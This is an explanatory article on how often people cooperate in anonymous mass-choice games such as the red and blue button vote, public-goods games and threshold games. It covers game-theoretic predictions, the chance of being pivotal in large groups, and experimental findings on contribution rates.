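# How often people cooperate in anonymous mass-choice games, and why game theory mispredicts them

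## What an anonymous mass-choice game is

In an anonymous mass-choice game, many people who don't know one another choose privately, and what each of them receives depends on the totals. In a well-known example, the red and blue button vote, everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% do, only the people who pressed red survive.

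Versions of the question go viral from time to time. The writer Tim Urban started the 2026 round in April, and the YouTube star MrBeast soon repeated it (Soave, *Reason*, 2026). In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), a survey of American adults, 64% said they would press blue, although red guarantees a player's own survival. Researchers have long run similar games with money in place of lives. In these games, standard game theory with self-interested players often predicts that they will do little or nothing to help the group, yet a large share of real players help.

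### The parts of a game

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), an early review of the experiments, defines a game as a system of payoffs that depend on the combination of choices the players make. The players are the people whose choices count, such as everyone on earth in the button vote or perhaps four students in a laboratory. They may choose between two buttons, or choose any sum of money from nothing to $10. A payoff is what a player receives for a given combination of choices. In the simplest mass-choice games, it depends only on the player's own choice and on how many others chose each option.

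What each player knows also matters. Players usually know the rules and the size of the group but not what anyone else is choosing. The game may be repeated or one-shot. A one-shot game, such as the button vote, happens once, so there is no later round in which to reward, punish or learn.

The usual wording of the button vote does not cover a result of exactly 50% blue, so the payoffs are, strictly speaking, incomplete.

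Researchers call choosing the group-serving option "cooperating" and choosing the self-serving one "defecting". These terms describe the choice regardless of motive, so a player who presses the cooperative button by accident still counts as a cooperator.

### Three forms

The many-player prisoner's dilemma grew out of a story about two bank robbers. The police offer each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the partner serves ten years; if both confess, each serves five years; if neither does, each serves one. Confessing is better for each robber whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years when they could have served one.

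*Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) describes a three-player version played with poker chips. Each player privately puts a blue or a red chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1 and affects nobody else. A red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two players $1.

| Others choosing blue | You choose blue | You choose red |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 | $2 |
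| 1 | $0 | $1 |
| 0 | –$1 | $0 |

Red pays $1 more in every row. But if all three players choose red, they each get nothing, while if all three choose blue, they each get $1. Dawes's 1980 review defines a social dilemma by these two features: each person earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect.

In a public-goods game, each player keeps money or puts it in a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. If there are four players and the organiser doubles the pool, each dollar put in becomes $2, and each player gets 50 cents of it. The amount each player gets per dollar put in, here 0.5, is the marginal per-capita return (MPCR).

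| Others giving their $10 | You give $10 | You keep $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $20 | $25 |
| 2 | $15 | $20 |
| 1 | $10 | $15 |
| 0 | $5 | $10 |

A player who gives always ends up $5 poorer than if they had kept their money, so this game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma when the choice is all or nothing. But experimenters often let players give any part of their money, so a player can cooperate partially. Each dollar given adds the same amount to the common benefit, no matter how much is already in the pool.

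Researchers use these names inconsistently. In *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, Capraro and Barcelo (2015) use "N-person prisoner's dilemma" only for a game in which the benefit a cooperator creates is divided among the whole group, so each share shrinks as the group grows. In what they call the standard public-goods game, every player receives the full benefit. The two rules create very different incentives in a group of a hundred, so comparing cooperation rates requires checking each game's payoff rule as well as its name.

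In a threshold game, players get a benefit only if enough of them contribute. For example, ten neighbours can each pay $2 towards a street lamp that is worth $10 to each of them. The lamp is installed only if at least six pay, and those who paid get no refund if it isn't.

| Others paying | You pay | You do not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | –$2 | $0 |
| Exactly 5 | $8 | $0 |
| 6 or more | $8 | $10 |

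On the middle row the player is pivotal, meaning that their choice decides whether the group meets the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the same structure as a "voter's dilemma", in which supporters of a candidate each decide whether to take the trouble to vote. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that such games fit the classic stories about neglected common resources, including Aristotle's and Hume's, better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The button vote is also a threshold game, but an unusual one, because a player who presses blue loses nothing if the blue side wins.

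### Dominant choices and equilibrium

A choice is strictly dominant if it leaves the player better off than the alternative whatever the others do. The red chip is strictly dominant, and so is keeping the $10 in the public-goods game. A choice is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. The red button is weakly dominant for a player who cares only about surviving, because everyone survives if blue wins and only those who pressed red survive if blue loses. Withholding the $2 for the street lamp is neither strictly nor weakly dominant, because a neighbour whose contribution decides the outcome does better by paying.

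A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only their own. Three red chips form an equilibrium, because a player who switched to blue would go from $0 to –$1. If all three players choose blue, any one of them could go from $1 to $2 by switching to red, so that is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Dawes calls the all-red result a "deficient" equilibrium, since everyone prefers another outcome the group could have reached.

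The street lamp game has more than one equilibrium. If nobody pays, a lone payer would lose $2 and get no lamp, so nobody has a reason to start. If exactly six pay, each of the six is pivotal, since the lamp would be lost if any of them pulled out, and the other four already enjoy it for free, so nobody has a reason to change. Selfish players in a threshold game may therefore cooperate or not, depending on what each believes the others will do, and the equilibrium idea alone does not determine which six would pay.

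### What anonymity and large numbers remove

By 1980 psychologists had run perhaps a thousand experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, most of them with two people playing each other repeatedly. Dawes thought these experiments were a poor guide to larger groups. In the repeated two-person game, each player knows what the other did, bears all the harm of the other's defection, and can retaliate in the next round. Much of the cooperation therefore comes from reputation and punishment. In a large anonymous group, the harm from one defection spreads thinly over many people, and none of them can tell whom to blame. Promises also lose their force because nobody can tell who broke one.

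In an anonymous game, defectors don't have to fear a confrontation with the other players. Dawes and two colleagues had one group choose in public during a trial run for a study with substantial sums at stake. The cooperators were so hostile to the three defectors that the three stayed behind until the others were likely to be far away.

People in a large crowd also can't see their own influence on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume making this point around 1740. Hume argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. A player in a threshold game can take this reasoning further and conclude that contributing is futile if few others do it and superfluous if many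 do. Kreuder (2026) observes in *Pressing the Button* that when more than eight billion people are pressing buttons, one press is almost certain not to decide the result.

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or gives them a separate reward for taking part. He thought this held even when all the members agree on the goal and how to reach it. Olson's dictionary article *collective action* (2008) illustrates the argument with farmers who would all gain from a tariff. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for it, and his dues are very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. His share of what his own effort achieves also shrinks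 as the group grows, from a tenth among ten identical members to a millionth among a million. He can't bargain by threatening to withdraw either, because the others would notice no difference if he did.

A farmer who pays nothing and still collects the higher price is a free rider. If every farmer tries to free ride, there is no lobbying and no tariff, so no farmer gets the higher price. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

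The part of the argument about shrinking shares applies only when a fixed benefit is divided among more people. A lighthouse serves each ship equally well however many pass, and a blue majority saves each person completely. In such cases, the prediction of free riding has to rest on how little one contribution is likely to change the outcome.

### Selfish players and players who reason correctly

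Olson allowed that groups of altruistic or irrational people might act in their common interest, though he thought this possibility usually had no practical importance. Altruistic and irrational players differ in which assumption they violate. The forecast of zero contributions assumes that people want to maximise their own payoff, and that they correctly work out which choice does so. Either assumption can be false while the other is true.

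In the public-goods game with four players and a doubled pool, suppose Anna values a dollar for another player as much as 40 cents for herself. If she gives her $10, she ends up $5 poorer than if she had kept it, but the other three gain $15 between them, which is worth $6 to her. Giving is therefore the right choice for her. Ben cares only about his own money, but he misreads the instructions and believes the organiser will double his contribution and return it all to him, so he gives $10 too. The experimenter records two identical contributions, but a clearer explanation of the rules would probably stop Ben from giving and not change Anna's choice.

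Anna is not unusual. Dawes remarks that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 for each of them. He therefore separates the payoffs that an experimenter sets from the utilities that guide a choice, which include everything the player cares about, conscience and social norms among them. Gintis (2005) describes economic models based on the same principle. They still assume that players choose rationally, but they allow players to care about other people's payoffs and about how the game unfolds.

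Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argues that experimenters are usually premature when they announce, as they often do, that their subjects have violated a Nash equilibrium, because they have refuted a combination of assumptions about the players' preferences, rationality and knowledge. His objection is sound, but it does little to help a forecaster who knows only the money payoffs. The forecast of zero depends on all of those assumptions, so it can be wrong if any of them is.

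Departures from the bundle can also work against the group. Some people hold back because they hate to be the "sucker" whose contribution others exploit, even where contributing would benefit them. Others overlook a benefit, like workers who ignore a letter offering an insurance discount large enough to make joining the union worthwhile.

### Three ways to report a cooperation rate

Studies report the cooperation rate in at least three ways: as the share of players who cooperate, the share who contribute anything, or the share of the money contributed. The three figures are equal when every player has the same sum and must give all or none of it, but they can differ widely when players can give part of their money.

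| Players | Each gives | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10 | $30 |
| 2 | $5 | $10 |
| 3 | $1 | $3 |
| 2 | $0 | $0 |

Eight of the ten players (80%) contribute something, and together they put in $43 of a possible $100 (43%). The share of players who "cooperate" is 30% if the researcher counts only full contributions and 50% if half is enough. A headline could therefore call this group highly cooperative or mostly selfish without getting the numbers wrong.

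If players start with equal sums, the share of money contributed can't exceed the share of players who give something or fall below the share who give everything. Those limits help when a study reports only one figure, but they are wide. If a group contributed 43% of its money, we still can't tell how many of its members would press a cooperative button if they had to choose one or the other. A two-option experiment is a closer match to that choice. In one such experiment, Capraro and Barcelo asked online participants to join either Group A or Group B and reported the proportion who joined A, the cooperative group.

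In repeated games, the cooperation rate can also be the share of choices that were cooperative. Dawes cites an experiment by Bonacich in which members of five-person groups could talk to each other, and 93% of choices were cooperative. If each player chose five times, the remaining 7% could have come from 7% of the players defecting every time, or from 35% of them defecting once each.

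## Working out what game theory predicts

Anyone who knows a game's payoff rule can work out what game theory predicts for self-interested players before looking at any data. They suppose that a certain number of the other players cooperate, compare what one player would get from each choice, and repeat this for every possible number of cooperators. In a public-goods game, the player always gets more by not cooperating. In a threshold game, the better choice depends on how many others cooperate, so the player also needs to estimate how likely their own choice is to decide the outcome.

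### The public-goods game

Each player's payoff is:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × total contributions

The total includes the player's own contribution, so a player who gives one more dollar pays $1 and gets the MPCR back. If the MPCR is below 1, the player loses money on every dollar, whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is strictly dominant. But all N players receive the MPCR, so the group gets back N × MPCR for each dollar. If the MPCR is above 1/N, the group gains on every dollar and does best when everyone gives everything.

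Suppose four players have $10 each and the MPCR is 0.4, which lies between 1/4 and 1. Each dollar in the pool returns 40 cents to the giver and $1.60 to the group as a whole. If everyone keeps their money, each ends up with $10. If everyone gives it all, each gets 0.4 × $40 = $16. A player who keeps $10 while the other three give everything gets $22, and a lone giver gets $4. Giving the full $10 costs a player $6 whatever the others do, so game theory predicts a cooperation rate of zero.

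Outside those limits there is no dilemma. At an MPCR of 0.2, a dollar returns only 80 cents to the four players together, so the group does best if nobody gives. At 1.1, even a selfish player gives everything. Some papers instead report the multiplier, which is the MPCR times the number of players, N. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, for example, puts the dilemma at multipliers between 1 and N, which is the same condition.

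Game theory predicts that selfish players will give nothing whenever giving loses them money, however small the loss. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) used MPCRs of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.03 in groups of 4 to 100 people. A player who gave a token lost a quarter of its value at the highest MPCR and 97% at the lowest, but the prediction was zero in both cases and at the MPCR in between. It was also zero in all ten rounds of each experiment. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a selfish player gives nothing. Everyone can foresee this, so there is no reason to give in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

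### The rule for threshold games

Suppose every player in a threshold game gets a benefit V if at least k players contribute. Contributing costs c, which is less than V, and contributors don't get their money back if the group falls short.

| Others contributing | You contribute | You do not | Your gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| k − 2 or fewer | −c | 0 | −c |
| Exactly k − 1 | V − c | 0 | V − c |
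| k or more | V − c | V | −c |

Contributing costs a player c in every row but earns them V only in the middle one. The expected gain from contributing is therefore the chance of being pivotal times V, minus c. A self-interested player contributes only if the chance of being pivotal exceeds c/V.

In the street lamp game, where a $2 payment can secure a lamp worth $10, c/V is 0.2. A selfish neighbour pays only if they think there is more than a 20% chance that exactly five of the other nine will pay.

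The rule changes slightly when missing the threshold doesn't always cause a loss. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), players lose their endowment with probability r if their group misses its threshold. A player then gains from contributing only if their chance of being pivotal exceeds c/r, where c is the cost of contributing as a share of the endowment. If contributing costs 10% of the endowment and the risk of loss is 50%, the chance of being pivotal must exceed 20%.

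Players may also be unsure where the threshold lies. Suppose a player in a group of five is certain that all four others will contribute. If the threshold is three, the player's contribution is useless. If there is a 25% chance that the threshold is five instead of three, the player has the same chance of being pivotal and should contribute when c/V is 0.1, but not when it is 0.3. This fits a result in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games* that more uncertainty about the threshold drives contributions to zero if players don't value the project enough.

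### A worked example with five players

Suppose there are five players, three must contribute, the benefit V is $10 and the cost c is $1, so c/V is 0.1. If the players can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, a natural starting point is a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone contributes with the same probability p. When p is between 0 and 1, game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each player must be indifferent between contributing and not contributing, because a player who did better by contributing would always contribute. The chance of being pivotal must therefore equal c/V.

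A player is pivotal if exactly two of the other four contribute. There are six possible pairs, so:

6p²(1 − p)² = 0.1

This gives p(1 − p) ≈ 0.129, and p is about 0.85 or 0.15.

| Each other player's chance of contributing | Your chance of being pivotal | Your expected gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | –$0.86 |
| 15.2% | 10% | $0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | $2.75 |
| 84.8% | 10% | $0 |
| 95% | 1.4% | –$0.86 |

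In the 85% solution, the group reaches the threshold about 97% of the time, and each player ends up with $8.87 on average. In the 15% solution, the group succeeds less than 3% of the time, and each player averages about 13 cents.

The two solutions also differ in stability. The contribution rate tends to return to 85% after a small change, because players cut back when contributing stops being worthwhile above that rate and resume when it becomes worthwhile below it. Near 15%, a small rise makes contributing worthwhile and the rate climbs towards 85%, while a small fall sends it towards zero. The 15% solution is therefore a tipping point, and a forecaster shouldn't expect a group to settle there.

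As in the street lamp game, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, which brings the total number of symmetric equilibria to three. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) shows that when the threshold is above one and below the size of the group, such a game almost always has either three symmetric equilibria or only the one in which nobody contributes. It has three if c/V is below the highest chance of being pivotal that any value of p can produce. Here that maximum is 37.5%, so if contributing cost $4 instead of $1, the only symmetric equilibrium would be the one in which nobody contributes.

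The players might also take different roles. It is an equilibrium for exactly three of the five to contribute, just as it is for exactly six of the ten neighbours to pay in the street lamp game. Any three players can be the contributors, so there are ten such equilibria, compared with 210 in the street lamp game. Each produces the benefit at the lowest possible cost, but strangers choosing privately have no way to agree on who should pay.

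### Palfrey and Rosenthal on refunds

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) is the standard analysis of these games. It compares a rule under which contributors lose their money if the group falls short with one under which they get it back. Under both rules, it is an equilibrium for the efficient number of players to contribute. Adding a refund preserves every equilibrium in which players choose with certainty and creates new ones. For example, if three contributions are needed and only one of our five players contributes, that player would regret it without a refund but loses nothing with one, so the outcome is an equilibrium only with the refund.

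They also found that for every mixed equilibrium without a refund there is one with a refund and more expected contributors. In the five-player game, the refund changes the condition for indifference because a contributor now pays only when the group succeeds. If exactly two of the others contribute, contributing gains the player $9. If three or four do, it wastes $1. These balance when:

0.9 × 6p²(1 − p)² = 0.1 × [4p³(1 − p) + p⁴]

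With a refund, the only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.849, so the upper equilibrium barely moves from 0.848. The refund has a larger effect on the tipping point at 15%, which disappears. A selfish player now does better by contributing at any contribution rate between zero and 85%. An equilibrium with no contributions still exists, but only because a player who is certain that nobody else will contribute has nothing to gain or lose by contributing. A forecaster should therefore check whether a game has a refund.

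### What happens to these equilibria in larger groups

Palfrey and Rosenthal observed that mixed equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows large. If the threshold stays at three-fifths of the group, the highest possible chance of being pivotal is 37.5% with five players, 26% with ten, about 8% with a hundred and less than 0.1% with a million. When c/V is 0.1, a group of a hundred has no mixed equilibrium, because no value of p gives a player a 10% chance of being pivotal.

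The equilibria in which exactly k players contribute still exist however many people play. But in a million-player game where k is 600,000, each contributor would have to be sure that exactly 599,999 others were contributing.

Game theory still predicts that large groups will fail when players' costs differ. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) studied a game in which each player knows only their own cost and contributes if it is below V times the chance of being pivotal. As the group grows, this cut-off falls, so a smaller share of players contributes, but the group still needs the same fraction of its members to do so. Battaglini and Palfrey proved that beyond some finite size, nobody contributes in any symmetric equilibrium, not even people with tiny costs.

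The prediction can change if the threshold grows more slowly than the group. Battaglini and Palfrey find that the dividing line is a threshold proportional to the group's size to the power 2/3, so that a group a thousand times larger needs a hundred times as many contributors. If the threshold grows more slowly than that, there is an equilibrium in which success becomes almost certain in very large groups, but if it grows faster, groups fail completely once they are large enough.

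The simplest example of a slow-growing threshold is a constant one. Suppose three contributors are enough however large the crowd is, with c/V still 0.1. The formulas in Nöldeke and Peña's paper then give a stable equilibrium with about 4.7 expected contributors in a very large crowd. As the group grows, the cooperation rate falls towards zero, from 85% among five players to about 0.5% among a thousand, but a large group still succeeds about 85% of the time. A very low predicted cooperation rate therefore doesn't imply that the group will fail.

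When one contributor is enough, the game is called the volunteer's dilemma. In any equilibrium, at least one player volunteers with some probability, because a player who expected nobody else to volunteer would gain by doing so. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) summarises the standard predictions that, in larger groups, each player is less likely to volunteer and the group is less likely to get any volunteer. With c/V at 0.1, the chance that each player volunteers falls from 90% in a pair to 44% in a group of five and about 2% in a group of a hundred. The chance that somebody volunteers falls much less, from 99% to 94% and then 90%.

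### The chance of being pivotal in a large crowd

In the mixed equilibria above, every player knows exactly how likely the others are to contribute. A real player facing a large crowd has at best a rough idea of the share who will cooperate, such as "probably between 40% and 60%".

We can write that belief as a probability density f over the cooperating share. The total area under the density curve is 1, and the area over any range is the probability that the share falls in that range. If the player thinks that every share between 40% and 60% is equally likely and that no other share is possible, the curve is flat over a width of 0.2, so its height is 5.

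With N players, the possible shares are about 1/N apart. The player is pivotal at only one of them, the share just short of the threshold k/N. The area above that narrow slot is its height times its width, so:

chance of being pivotal ≈ f(k/N) / N

With a million players, a threshold of one half and the belief just described, the chance of being pivotal is 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000. A selfish player would contribute only if the benefit were more than 200,000 times the cost. If the player were instead confident that between 70% and 90% would cooperate, f would be close to zero at one half, so that chance would be much smaller.

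Many older calculations assumed that each voter supports a candidate with a known, fixed probability. The table compares that assumption with real uncertainty about the probability, for a player who is pivotal if exactly half of one million others contribute.

| Belief about each other player's chance of contributing | Chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | About 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 50.5% | About 1 in 6.5 trillion trillion |
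| Between 40% and 60%, all equally likely | About 1 in 200,000 |
| Between 0% and 100%, all equally likely | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first two figures differ so much because the total of a million independent choices is very predictable. If each person contributes with probability 50.5%, the expected number of contributors is 505,000, and the actual number is almost always within about 1,000 of that. A tie at 500,000 is ten standard deviations below the expected number. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) shows that, in general, the chance of a tie shrinks like 1 over the square root of the number of voters when support is exactly even, and exponentially when it isn't.

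Barnett's *Why You Should Vote* (2020) quotes a well-known example of the fixed-probability method from the philosopher Jason Brennan. In an election with about 122 million voters, each of whom supports the better candidate with probability 50.5%, a vote for a candidate worth $33 billion to the country has an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, objects that Brennan in effect assumes that the election is close but not tied, then finds that a tie is unlikely. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with about 2.5 million voters, came down to a single vote, a result that is practically impossible under such a model. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, attributes the mistake to assuming that voters know the split in advance, and notes that Good and Mayer had published the correct formula in 1975.

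Ord also gives a minimum for the chance of being decisive that doesn't require a full curve of beliefs. If the curve has a single peak, then on at least one side of the halfway point it never falls as it approaches the middle. The total probability on that side is at least the underdog's chance of winning. The curve is lowest at the middle when this probability is spread evenly over the n/2 results on that side, so the chance of a tie is at least the underdog's chance of winning divided by n/2. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 5n. For a two-thirds majority, the probability may be spread over two-thirds of the possible results, so the minimum is somewhat lower.

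Assuming a single peak is reasonable for most elections, which have polls and past results. It is less safe for an unfamiliar game. A player might expect either nearly everyone or hardly anyone to cooperate, and then f could be very small at a threshold of one half.

### How concern for others changes the calculation

As the crowd grows, each player's chance of being pivotal shrinks. A selfish player's benefit from being pivotal stays the same, so contributing eventually stops being worthwhile. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan showed that this need not be true of people who care about others. A larger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but such a vote also affects more people, and the two effects roughly cancel.

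In a threshold game, suppose a player values a dollar for each other person at a fraction α of a dollar for themselves. A pivotal contribution is then worth V to the player directly, plus αV for each of the other N − 1 people. Multiplying by the chance of being pivotal gives:

expected gain ≈ fV/N + αfV − c

The first term is the selfish part, and it approaches zero as N grows. The second term does not depend on N, so in a very large crowd, the player should contribute if αf is greater than c/V.

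With a million players, V = $10, c = $1 and f = 5, the selfish part is worth 0.005 cents. If the player values a stranger's dollar at 5 cents, the social part is worth $2.50, which is more than the $1 cost. The social part would still be worth $2.50 with a billion players.

The argument is easiest to apply to voting. Ord cites Gelman, Silver and Edlin's estimate that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Suppose electing the better candidate would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. For a selfish voter, the expected benefit of voting is less than a thousandth of a cent. For a voter who values strangers' interests at a tenth of their own, it is about $25, which may well outweigh the trouble of going to the polls. Edlin and colleagues add that turnout partly corrects itself. When fewer people vote, each vote is more likely to be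 decisive and the result still affects the same number of people, so voting becomes more worthwhile.

The cancellation requires the benefit to reach everyone in full. If the group divides a fixed sum, the total at stake doesn't grow with N, and the social part shrinks too. The player's concern must also grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Someone who cares about "the group" equally whether it has a thousand members or a billion will behave more like a selfish player as the crowd grows. If the player thinks the result is practically certain, f is tiny, and even a strong concern for others may not be enough to make them cooperate. The same reasoning works with lives in place of dollars, although in the button vote, what a player loses by pressing blue depends on which side wins.

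### Common mistakes

Zero cooperation is the right prediction only if defecting always gives a higher payoff, which isn't so in the street lamp game. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* notes that a threshold game can sustain contributions even when people play it only once, if the reward is large enough. People often call any conflict between the individual and the group a prisoner's dilemma and predict zero cooperation anyway.

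Reporting one equilibrium as "the" prediction is also a mistake. The five-player game has equilibria with cooperation rates of 0%, 15%, 60% and 85%, so an analyst who has already seen the data can nearly always find one close to the observed rate. It is better to choose an equilibrium before seeing the data and give a reason. Nöldeke and Peña focus on the symmetric equilibrium with the highest payoff, which is the 85% one here, because it is stable and is the best that players can do without assigning roles. But the equilibrium with no contributions is also stable, and the payoffs alone don't determine which of the two a group of strangers will reach.

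The third mistake is to treat "rational" as if it meant "self-interested". CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, an economics textbook chapter, describes farmers who would each earn $22 if they all contributed to an irrigation project. It predicts that none will contribute if they care only about their own monetary payoff. Without that condition, the prediction can change completely. In the four-player game with an MPCR of 0.4, giving a dollar costs the giver 60 cents and brings the other three players $1.20 in total. A rational player therefore gives everything if they value other people's dollars at more than half of their own, and nothing if they value them at less than half. Anna, who values them at 40 cents each, was right to give when the MPCR was 0.5, but at 0.4 she should keep her money. Selfish players may also contribute by mistake, as models of noisy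 choice assume.

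## Starting from the usual cooperation rate

Game theory predicts that selfish players will give nothing in a public-goods game with an MPCR below 1. In experiments, first-time players of such games usually give between 40% and 60% of their money. A forecaster does better to start from that range than from zero, and then adjust for the features of the particular game. The range suits games in which every contribution adds to the benefit, and it refers to the share of their money that players give, not the share of players who give.

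### What people give the first time

Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, set out to make free riding as likely as possible. They contacted 32 high school students in Wisconsin only by telephone and post, which minimized social pressure. Each student had 225 tokens and could keep a token for 1 cent or put it in a group fund. The fund paid out about 2.2 cents per token, divided equally among 80 people, so a student who put in a token got back about 3% of its value. The students still put in 42% of their tokens. However, the group of 80 was fictional, and some of the 32 students may have suspected this.

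Marwell and Ames also asked six economists and a sociologist what theory predicted for a game of this kind. Of the six who made a prediction, five said theory implied little or no giving. The panel's forecasts averaged about 20% of the tokens, roughly half what the students gave.

In most of the other eleven experiments, average giving was also between 40% and 60%. Students who had played before gave 47%. Students playing for five times as much money gave between 28% and 35%, and first-semester graduate students in economics gave 20%. New university students who believed they were playing with the future residents of their own dormitory floor gave 84% when the floor had to spend the fund's earnings together, for instance on a party or a hi-fi, but 43% when each resident could take a share in cash.

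Many players seem to have had a norm in mind. When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, more than three-quarters of the non-economics students said about half or more. Their definitions of fairness only weakly predicted how much they gave. The students who gave the most set a high standard and also said they had thought about fairness when they chose.

Forty years later, *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023) measured the same thing more cleanly. Participants made one decision, in groups of four, with no feedback, after correctly answering questions about the payoffs. The main experiments had 716 participants: British adults on the recruitment site Prolific, Innsbruck students online, and Innsbruck students in a laboratory. Each sample played under three sets of payoffs, and the nine resulting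 averages ranged from 40% to 50%. Each average came from about 80 people, so chance alone would produce a spread of about that size.

Individual contributions varied far more than the averages did. Their standard deviation was around 30 percentage points, so few people contributed close to the mean of 44%.

Struwe and colleagues asked participants to guess what others would give before choosing their own contributions, which could have affected the results. In *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 27 studies with 711 groups, Zelmer (2003) found that contributions were lower when players were first asked about their expectations. Struwe and colleagues therefore recruited another 236 people and reversed the order of the two questions. Contributions did not differ significantly.

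### What happens when people play again

Giving usually falls when players repeat the game. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested two explanations. Players might need practice to see that free riding pays, or they might understand this from the start but cooperate early on to keep others cooperating. Seventy economics undergraduates played ten rounds in groups of five, each receiving 50 tokens per round, with an MPCR of 0.5. Thirty "partners" stayed in the same group throughout. The other 40, the "strangers", joined a new group after every round, so they had little to gain from encouraging others to cooperate.

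| Round | Partners: tokens given | Partners giving nothing | Strangers: tokens given | Strangers giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 17% | 51% | 15% |
| 5 | 37% | 33% | 46% | 15% |
| 10 | 12% | 70% | 24% | 43% |
| All ten | 33% | 34% | 41% | 21% |

The partners gave less than the strangers in every round. If strategic motives had sustained giving, the partners would have given more, at least in the early rounds. Even in round 10, when giving could no longer influence later rounds, nine of the 30 partners gave an average of 39% of their tokens. Five of those nine had given nothing in some earlier round, so they evidently knew they could free ride and chose not to in round 10.

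Andreoni then surprised half of the players after round 10 by announcing another ten rounds. The partners' average giving returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round 1 level. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later, when Andreoni stopped the game because he had run out of money to pay the players. If players had given less only because they had learned to free ride, they would have had no reason to start giving again.

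Only 15 partners and 20 strangers played the restart, but later experimenters have seen the same jump. *Cooperation over finite horizons* describes a robust pattern in which people give a lot early, give less towards the end, and give more again after a surprise restart. Experienced players show the same pattern. Andreoni's finding that strangers give more than partners is less secure, because groups that stayed together gave more across Zelmer's 27 studies.

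Researchers still disagree about why giving falls. Some players may cut back when others give less than they expected, and slow learning may explain part of the decline, even though giving rises again after a restart. A forecaster can predict the fall without knowing its cause, but needs the MPCR, because giving falls much further when the return is low.

Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues showed this in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game* (2020), a study of 648 Americans recruited online. Participants played ten rounds in groups of three, with new partners each round. Isaac, Walker and Thomas found much the same in a laboratory in Arizona in 1984, with groups of four and ten that stayed together throughout.

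| Experiment | MPCR | First round | Tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas | 0.30 | 43% | 17% |
| Van den Berg and colleagues | 0.37 | 38% | 17% |
| Isaac, Walker and Thomas | 0.75 | 60% | 57% |
| Van den Berg and colleagues | 0.83 | 68% | 61% |

At a low return, giving fell by more than half in ten rounds. At a high return it hardly fell.

### How the return on a contribution changes the rate

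A higher MPCR makes giving cheaper for the giver and more valuable to everyone else, so it should raise contributions. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) reports that larger groups did worse when each contribution also returned less to each member. An experimenter has to keep group size fixed to isolate the effect of the return.

Van den Berg and colleagues did this in more detail than anyone before them, using twelve MPCRs between 0.37 and 0.83. Averaged over all ten rounds, giving rose steeply up to an MPCR of about 0.55, then more slowly, and levelled off at about 63% above 0.7. They estimated that 80% of the total increase came below 0.58. The first round showed a similar but less pronounced pattern. These results suggest that raising the MPCR from 0.4 to 0.5 increases giving much more than raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, which has little effect.

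Struwe and colleagues expected the same effect in a single decision but did not find it. Giving averaged 42% at an MPCR of 0.4 and 42% at 0.8. A third condition kept the MPCR at 0.8 but halved the endowment, so that the most a group could earn was the same as in the 0.4 condition. Giving there averaged 47%. None of the differences was statistically significant. With all the samples combined, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, so it would have been very unlikely to miss a gap as large as the 30 points between the lowest and highest returns in van den Berg and colleagues' first round.

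The conflict may come from a difference between the two experiments. Van den Berg and colleagues' participants played two practice rounds before the first one that counted, and they knew that nine more would follow. Struwe and colleagues' participants chose once and had nothing to compare the payoffs with. They expected others to give about the same amount at both returns, and those who expected more gave more. If players mainly match what they expect from others, a higher return changes their giving only when it changes their expectations.

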